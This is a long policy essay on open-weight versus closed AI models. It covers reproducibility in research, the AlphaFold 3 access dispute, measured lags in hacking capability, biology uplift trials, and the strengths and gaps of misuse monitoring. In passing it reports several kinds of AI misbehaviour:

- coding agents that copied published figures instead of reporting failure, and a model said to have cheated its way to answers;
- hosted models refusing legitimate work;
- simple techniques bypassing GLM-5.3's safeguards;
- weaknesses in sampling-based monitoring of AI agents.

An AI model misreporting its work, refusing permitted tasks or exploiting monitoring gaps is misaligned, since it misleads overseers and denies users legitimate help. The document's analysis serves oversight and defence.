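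Dunivin attributes the trend towards open-weight models largely to markets, platforms and geography. A desire for reproducible science should have increased the use of Western open-weight models too. After adjusting for field and date, researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. The trend has made papers more reproducible, whatever the motive, but restrictions on Chinese models would now affect a substantial part of science.

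### When a closed model is enough

If people can check a result without the model, it matters little how the model works or whether it still exists. Mathematics has the clearest example. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A sceptic can recheck it with a copy of the proof and the checking program, without using Claude.

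But the proof establishes only the mathematical result. Outsiders would need access to the model to test claims about how often Claude can find such proofs or how much of the work it did alone.

Checking is less straightforward in other fields. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two closed systems on rerunning published analyses. Claude Code got more than 93% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's newer coding agent, also called Codex, got about 63%. Some tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to say so. Claude Code always did so when it could not see the paper, but its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% when it could, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting the failure.

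Studies of how people use AI also need closed models. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT changes its users' opinions has to study ChatGPT, because a study of an open-weight model with few users would not answer that question. Michaelov and colleagues accept this exception and make another for research on the harm that popular products may cause.

The most capable models are closed, though open ones trail by only about four months on average. For a task that the best models can barely do, a few months can determine whether the research is possible. Closed models also require no special hardware from the user, which matters to a sociologist without a computing team, but hosted models sometimes refuse legitimate work in sensitive fields.

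Closed models have a smaller lead in specialist work. Miller and colleagues report that researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and that one of these models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at many chemistry tasks.

### What published weights leave out

Without the training data, a researcher often can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced one it was trained on. Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical exam. If the questions were in its training data, the score may reflect little more than memorisation. Having the weights makes it easier to probe for memorised text, but researchers need the training data to check directly whether it included the questions.

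None of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied came with its original training data. Fully open models fill this gap, and Ai2 gives several examples from its own Olmo family:

- Researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded copies of test questions. With the help of versions saved during training, they showed that such copies can make a model's progress look better than it is.
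- Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins compared the date at which Olmo's knowledge supposedly ends with the information that the model actually relies on. They also studied demographic bias in medical uses.
- A team that included scientists from the MD Anderson Cancer Center used a search engine for huge text collections to investigate how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names.

Ai2 has an interest in promoting its own models, but its argument holds for these questions, since outside researchers cannot search training data that a company keeps private. However, fully open models are usually less capable than the best open-weight ones, so a researcher may have to choose between a model whose training they can inspect and one capable enough to show the behaviour they want to study.

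Michaelov and colleagues point out that even with a completely open model, a researcher may still choose the wrong test or mistake a correlation for a cause. Some questions also require training the same model several times from different random starting points to see which features arise by chance. This is affordable for small models but hardly for the largest.

### What closed providers could offer

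Companies could remove many of these obstacles without publishing weights. They could start by letting researchers choose an exact version of a model and guaranteeing that it stays the same. OpenAI already offers dated versions and says it does not change them in ways that affect the answers. Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps that promise.

Lasting access is harder to get. In 2023, according to AI Snake Oil, OpenAI kept dated versions for only three months. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster timeline. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but probably few university departments could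 afford it. Researchers would need access for years after publication, and a company has little commercial reason to keep an old model running for the few people who want to check a paper.

Providers could also offer the language model without the hidden instructions and filters, and show the probabilities behind its answers. OpenAI once did both with GPT-3. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that now lets researchers look up the probability of any word they choose.

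GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* explores how companies might give outside researchers deeper access than the public gets while keeping control of the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already lets scientists examine the internals of open-weight models on its machines for free, and a closed developer could build something similar. Miller and colleagues explain that companies hesitate because competitors might learn more if researchers can see more of the model.

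The access that scientists do have tends to serve a different purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to organisations it had approved. Approved laboratories gain a capable tool, but a laboratory that wants to repeat their work also needs OpenAI's approval.

### AlphaFold 3

The limits of restricted access became a public dispute in biology in 2024. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its sister company for drug discovery, described the model in *Nature* that May. The code and weights of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, were public, but this time the companies withheld both and provided pseudocode, an outline of the method that a computer cannot run.

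Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work, initially limited to ten predictions a day. The site covered only a short list of small molecules, so they couldn't test the model on new drug candidates. DeepMind said it wanted to make the model widely accessible without harming Isomorphic's business.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter to *Nature* objecting that the journal had waived its own code-sharing rules and that outsiders could not verify one of the paper's central claims, about how well the model handled drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature*'s editors replied that they sometimes make exceptions, citing biosecurity and their wish for private companies to keep publishing their research. Some other developers have tried to address biosecurity concerns by leaving hazardous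 data out of training.

Within days of the paper, DeepMind promised to release the model to academics within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could apply for the weights. The terms also forbade using the model's predictions to train a competitor. This access was enough for university scientists to check the paper, and the restrictions protected Isomorphic's commercial position.

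By then other teams had begun to rebuild the model from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu and the American startup Chai Discovery released their own versions before DeepMind's weights came out. Researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which they published with its training code under a licence that allows commercial use. They reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. The OpenFold consortium released a preview of another open version in October 2025.

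These teams could manage without DeepMind's weights because most of the training data they needed, a collection of known protein structures, was already public, and the model was far cheaper to train than a leading language model. Withholding the weights delayed outsiders by a few months. Few universities could reproduce a leading closed language model in this way.

AlphaFold 3's 2024 terms bar drug companies from using its original weights, but these companies now have several open alternatives. The most advanced work, however, has become more secretive. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design system that it described as considerably more accurate than AlphaFold 3, but released neither the weights nor enough detail for others to rebuild the system.

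## How much danger a published model adds

Three kinds of evidence help show how dangerous a published model is. Tests measure what the model can do in a laboratory, uplift trials measure how much better people do a task with it than with the tools they would otherwise use, and incident reports record harm that investigators have traced to it. A high test score doesn't prove harm, because a model may pass a hard test and still be little use to a beginner. Nor does a lack of reported harm prove safety, since a criminal may use a model for months without anyone learning which one it was. Most of the recent evidence on hacking comes from tests, while the most informative trials with people are in biology.

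### What the AI Security Institute measured

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of the capability lag in hacking, which is how long open-weight models take to match the ability of closed ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, two candidates for the leading open-weight model, and looked for the closed models with the most similar results.

It used 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 required an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus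 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison is least certain at the expert level, where a single task can change the score by 12.5 percentage points because there are only eight.

AISI also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

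Together, the two tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
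| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The figures for short tasks are the fairer comparison, because V4-Pro's cheap run on the network also made less progress. All prices are the developers' advertised ones, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' machines, so the real cost may differ.

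An attacker might get better results from these models than AISI did, because AISI made no special effort to tune them or improve their performance. But the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that does well in these simulations might fail quickly against a well-run bank. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

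### How other measurements compare

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The full report draws on CAISI's own tests and results that Z.ai reported.

A newer or larger open-weight model isn't necessarily better at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and reported that it performed significantly below the latest closed models with strong hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

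Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Open-weight model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
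| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best models since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

V4-Pro was eight months behind on one set of tests and five months behind on another, so the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. The last row therefore does not prove that the lag in hacking has grown since GLM-5.2. The fall from AISI's 2025 range is better evidence of a trend because the same institute made both measurements, though it published few details of the earlier tests.

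A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### The lag as time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before everyone has an equally capable model without safeguards. Anthropic gave selected defenders this kind of head start when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Anthropic's own staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

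The lag before a comparable open-weight model arrives gives defenders less useful time than its measured length suggests, because they have to get access to the closed model, check what it finds, write a fix and persuade people to install it. If an open-weight model arrives after five months and a hospital takes six to update its equipment, the hospital is unprotected for a month, even though the software's maker released the fix in time. An organisation without access to the closed model can install other people's fixes but cannot search its own systems as thoroughly.

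AISI's July results did not settle whether open-weight models would soon repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but GLM-5.3 provided early evidence.

### GLM-5.3 from announcement to autumn tests

On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would withhold its new model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and arranged for vetted security partners to examine it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models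 for cybersecurity work. A two-week delay gives a developer enough time to discover a serious problem with a model, but is far too short for software worldwide to be repaired.

On September 17, CAISI published its assessment and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's report followed on September 29 and focused on exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language summary of the findings.

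That is 12% against 14%, if both models had the same number of attempts, and chance could easily account for a difference of six. On this test, an open-weight model had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it. Barry's index shows less progress, since it matches open models with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which came out before Mythos. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually strong at building exploits and weaker at other parts of hacking. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) is therefore a broader headline than the evidence supports. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) keeps to what Anthropic measured.

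Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models, though its finding about hacking ability has some support from CAISI, which doesn't sell models. The finding about safeguards matters most for people who use the model through a hosting company, because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

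Lambert replied on October 6 that there was still little public evidence of new harm, and he accused the leading critics of open models of making predictions that were about to fail.

Several groups have tested the model since then. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave it 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it refused none of them and completed three at least once. This is a lenient standard, because failed attempts might alert a real victim. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails its leading rivals. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the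 Japanese government's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's.

Irregular also found a weakness in tests of this kind. It had planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model had memorized in training helped it find the flaw. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered one, which is much easier than finding a previously unknown flaw. Irregular has observed the same effect in closed models, so memorization may inflate the scores of both open and closed models without changing the lag very much.

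The most realistic test came from Epoch AI. Developers of the Firefox browser publish code fixes before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, giving it only information that was public when each version came out. For all six, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, with the fastest taking 12.

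The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. A similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. For the most recent Firefox versions, the model also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed it on October 27. The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker, but experienced researchers designed it. It shows that GLM-5.3 can do most of the technical work, but not that a beginner could have set up the experiment.

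These results may soon be out of date. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early test scores suggested to Ament and colleagues that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this work.

### What a lack of reported attacks shows

Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, according to Donweb's summary. That is reassuring only to the extent that people would have found out about the model's role in an attack. After a break-in, investigators may recover the attacker's software, but they usually can't tell from it which model helped write it. Hosting companies can search their records for an attacker's requests, but outsiders have no such records for a private copy. Counts of traced incidents will therefore tend to make open-weight models look safer than they are.

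To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose criminals used a published model in 20 serious attacks, and each attack had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model within six weeks. The chance that none would be linked is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so the absence of known cases would be quite weak evidence that no such attacks had happened. With 100 attacks, the chance would fall to less than 1%, so the absence of known cases would be strong evidence against attacks on that scale.

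The record counts most against the most extreme predictions. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminal hands. If banks and hospitals failed in many countries at once, everyone would notice, whichever model was responsible. GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos in at least one respect, and no such failures followed in the weeks after its release. But hardly anyone could have detected a 10% rise in the number of companies that ransomware gangs broke into.

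In June, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions are evidence of intent to misuse the model, but they don't show that an attack succeeded.

The "Black October" rush of critical flaws is also hard to interpret. It included flaws in widely used software such as GitLab, and Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. But the count of known flaws rises whether a defender reports a flaw or an attack exposes it, so some of the surge may come from defenders using their head start. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions of dollars from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, at the end of October, but he considers that industry a poor indicator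 because thieves were robbing it long before AI could help.

### Trials with people in biology

In biology, the worry is that a model could enable a beginner to make a dangerous pathogen. The most direct way to test this is to give beginners a model and see how they do. Active Site, a research organisation, did this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, using harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial, in which 153 beginners were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

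Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main series of procedures, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The results for single tasks are more informative. People with AI did somewhat better in four of the five, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Across the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

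Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, and the non-profit SecureBio found a much larger effect in tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered difficult questions from eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had scores for experts with only the internet on four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat those experts on three.

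The two trials' results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure well to somebody who then contaminates the sample or misjudges what healthy cells look like. The need for physical skill still seems to protect against misuse by beginners, but it offers less protection against a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge. Neither trial tested such biologists.

Both trials relied mainly on closed models, so they measured what AI adds to internet access rather than what a published model adds when people can already use hosted ones. In the second trial, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that was typical of hosted models in 2025, publishing an equally capable model would have added less danger than the fourfold effect suggests. The added danger grows if closed developers improve their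 safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards from a published model.

The trials are also becoming outdated. With a lag of four to ten months, open-weight models would have matched the closed models of mid-2025 by spring 2026 at the latest. The results therefore roughly indicate how much a published model could help a beginner several months ago, and probably underestimate how much the newest ones could help.

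OpenAI examined the risk of publication more directly before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of open-weight models already available for download. This is the comparison that the marginal-risk method requires, but it was based on models' test scores, with no human participants, and OpenAI had a reason to want the release to go ahead.

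### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Access to a capable model helps defenders much less in biology than in hacking, because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a pathogen. In hacking, attackers and defenders can use the same ability to find flaws, and experts disagree about who benefits more.

The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks wide access could favour defenders. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so it has less to gain from AI. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years without transforming crime.

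Yet Saxe regards open-weight models as a serious threat. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* explains that a hosted service might notice and block attackers who used its AI agent for a long operation. With GLM-5.2, they can run the agent on eight specialised chips in a warehouse where nobody is watching. He expects underground businesses to sell access to such models, much as they already sell malicious software. Since attackers have capable models anyway, he wants defenders to have better ones. He would make the best closed models widely available with monitoring, while American developers publish more weights.

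Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more, and Hugging Face did use GLM-5.2 to help deal with its July break-in. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that this argument was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. He wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities out of open release.

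Each is right about different targets. A browser company has skilled engineers and can send an update to nearly every user within days. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer rarely updates it, and finding a flaw sooner is little help if nobody can install a fix. Better models could help defenders overall while making the slowest ones easier to attack.

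The Firefox experiment also shows that a defender's fix can show an attacker where to look. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and shorten the time between writing a fix and sending it out. Large companies can follow this advice more easily than volunteer projects, where many people work on the code in public. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

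Much of the benefit to defenders comes from using capable models, which doesn't always require having the weights. A bank can check its own code with a closed model if the developer approves the bank's access. Attackers gain more from publication itself, because a private copy frees them from monitoring and account bans. Publication therefore favours defenders less than wide access in general does. Some defenders do need the weights, because they cannot send their data to an outside company, fail to get approval, or find that a hosted model refuses legitimate work, as happened to Hugging Face. Graphistry, which makes tools for security investigators, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for nearly state-of-the-art security work.

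The size of that group therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. If closed developers approve only a few hundred large organisations, most defenders will depend on published models, and withholding weights will hurt them. But if approval is quick and cheap, withholding a dangerous model hurts defenders much less.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on strengthening their own systems and those of businesses. Better security is worthwhile whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, but it takes time and is easier to finish before an equally capable model becomes public.

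## What monitoring of hosted models catches, misses and blocks

The case for controlled access relies heavily on monitoring, whose value depends on how much misuse the developer notices and how much legitimate work it stops by mistake.

### How monitoring works

Providers differ in the details, but the process generally has seven steps:

1. The provider checks who its customers are. It may ask for little more than an email address, or it may verify a company's identity before allowing sensitive work. OpenAI also refuses access from certain countries, including Russia.
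2. Software screens requests and answers. Programs called classifiers estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, and the provider decides whether a high score blocks the answer or only flags the conversation.
3. The provider keeps logs for a set period, so that staff can look back at what an account did before it attracted attention.
4. Investigators read flagged conversations and look for related accounts.
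5. The provider closes accounts that broke its rules.
6. It reports some cases to outsiders, such as the police, social media companies or other AI developers.
7. Engineers repair the safeguard, for example by training a classifier on harmful requests that it missed.

Identity checks and automatic blocking can prevent misuse. The later steps usually begin after the user has received an answer, so they limit further harm and make the next offender easier to catch.

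Companies that host models routinely report images of child sexual abuse to outsiders. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from software that compares files with the digital fingerprints of known images. This is the easiest kind of misuse to detect because a known image is illegal whoever uploads it, whereas a request for help with computer code may be innocent or criminal depending on the sender.

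### Why most flags are false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to detect even with an accurate screen. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million conversations with a model are malicious, and a screen catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

Catching the remaining five malicious conversations would hardly change that percentage. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half its flags to be right, the screen could flag only about one in every 100,000 harmless conversations.

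A second check can do some of the reviewing of flagged conversations. Suppose a slower, more expensive model rereads every flagged conversation, keeps 90% of the malicious ones flagged and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first screen | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
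| Still flagged after the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

With fewer than 200 conversations to review instead of 10,000, investigators can now read each one carefully, but the system misses 14 malicious conversations instead of five. The calculation assumes that the two models make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, more false alarms will remain.

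Anthropic monitors its own internal use of AI in a similar way. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a second stage that filters out false alarms and leaves researchers about 50 records of AI agents' work to read each week.

In the example, a provider that automatically blocks every flagged conversation stops 95 malicious users and interrupts about 10,000 innocent ones. That may be acceptable if the harm is severe and the innocent users can easily rephrase their requests. Closing all those accounts would be indefensible, since more than 99% of the owners did nothing wrong. Investigation is fairer, but it comes too late if a single answer can do the damage. Providers therefore have good reason to block flagged conversations about biology, where one success could be catastrophic, and to investigate suspected propaganda, which takes months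 of work to have any effect.

Automatic blocking also affects some users more than others. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million conversations are about computer security and all the false alarms are among them. Blocking would then wrongly stop one in five conversations about security and none about other subjects.

Providers can reduce false alarms by looking at several conversations together. If false flags occurred at random, an honest user with 20 conversations would have about a one-in-a-million chance of receiving three or more. But some honest users are flagged repeatedly because of their work. A security researcher, for example, may trigger the same screen every working day, so an investigator still has to find out who the user is and what the work is for.

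### What monitoring has caught

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on misuse they have found, and OpenAI's often cover political influence campaigns. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. They also appeared to supply posts to X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to Rybar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covered a network from China whose operators hid their identity while campaigning against new data centres in the United States. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

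The October 2026 cases were more elaborate. Russian operators had set up a research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The centre recruited local people, who produced much of its published research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

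A separate Iranian operation invented seven journalists and offered their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to news sites. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve articles, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have noticed.

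Monitoring gave OpenAI unusually good evidence in the Russian case. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that operatives had used ChatGPT to prepare updates for their bosses, and that these updates helped connect Russia to campaigns nobody had previously attributed to it. Without the logs, outsiders would have had to infer Russia's involvement from the published articles.

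But monitoring did more to expose the Iranian campaign than to prevent it. The articles that OpenAI identified appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. It is also unclear how much the operators needed AI. OpenAI observed that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made parts of the work easier. Losing ChatGPT may therefore have slowed the operators without stopping them.

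Anthropic's cases cover a wider range of misuse. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to judge how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation. According to the American broadcaster WDBO, the users included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists. Some had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and one request was for help making a virus more harmful.

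These reports show that monitoring catches real misuse by organised groups, some of them working for governments. Readers cannot tell from them whether monitoring catches most misuse, because each company chooses which cases to publish and has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant.

### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. This count can't be turned into a detection rate, the share of malicious users who are caught, because nobody knows how many malicious users exist. If one provider bans 1,000 of its 2,000 malicious users and another bans 10,000 of 100,000, the second has ten times as many bans but catches only 10% of its malicious users, compared with 50% for the first.

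The total is also a count of accounts, not people, so a fraudster who opens a new account after each ban can add dozens to it. Anthropic may also act against accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, as well as its usage policy, so the total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse. A rise could be due to more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

A provider could estimate its detection rate by asking testers to pose as attackers and counting how many its staff catch. It could also compare the accounts found by two detection methods. Suppose one finds 200 malicious accounts and the other finds 150, with 30 on both lists. The second method has found 15% of the first method's accounts. If it finds the same share of all malicious accounts, there are about 1,000 in total, of which the two methods together have caught 320. The estimated total is too low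 if both methods miss the same careful attackers, which seems likely. Even so, the estimate would be more informative than a count of bans.

### What monitoring misses

Country restrictions are easy to evade. The Russian and Iranian operators both reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. A ban may not last either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption.

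That operation used ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several models. One provider may see a request to translate an email and another a request to design a web page, while neither can tell that both are part of the same fraud. Providers can share information about suspicious accounts, but they may not know which other companies to warn. A user can also do the most incriminating part of the work with an open-weight model on a private machine, which no provider monitors.

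Providers can also fail to run the safeguards they have. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms during that period.

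The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to check the conversations it had kept. Apart from deliberate safety tests, this check flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. This is fairly reassuring about those contractors, but much less so about monitoring, because the company took eleven months to notice that a critical safeguard was off.

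Providers also monitor their own models for harmful actions that no user asked for. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's work on this problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

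METR's review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR said the company removed nothing and no conclusions changed. The doubts concern models that misbehave inside Anthropic, so they don't show how well the company catches malicious customers.

Monitoring is weak partly because it doesn't cover all traffic. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company checked all of the reasoning-based output from its common agent tools, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used software tools. If a model misbehaved in ten separate exchanges, a random 0.2% sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

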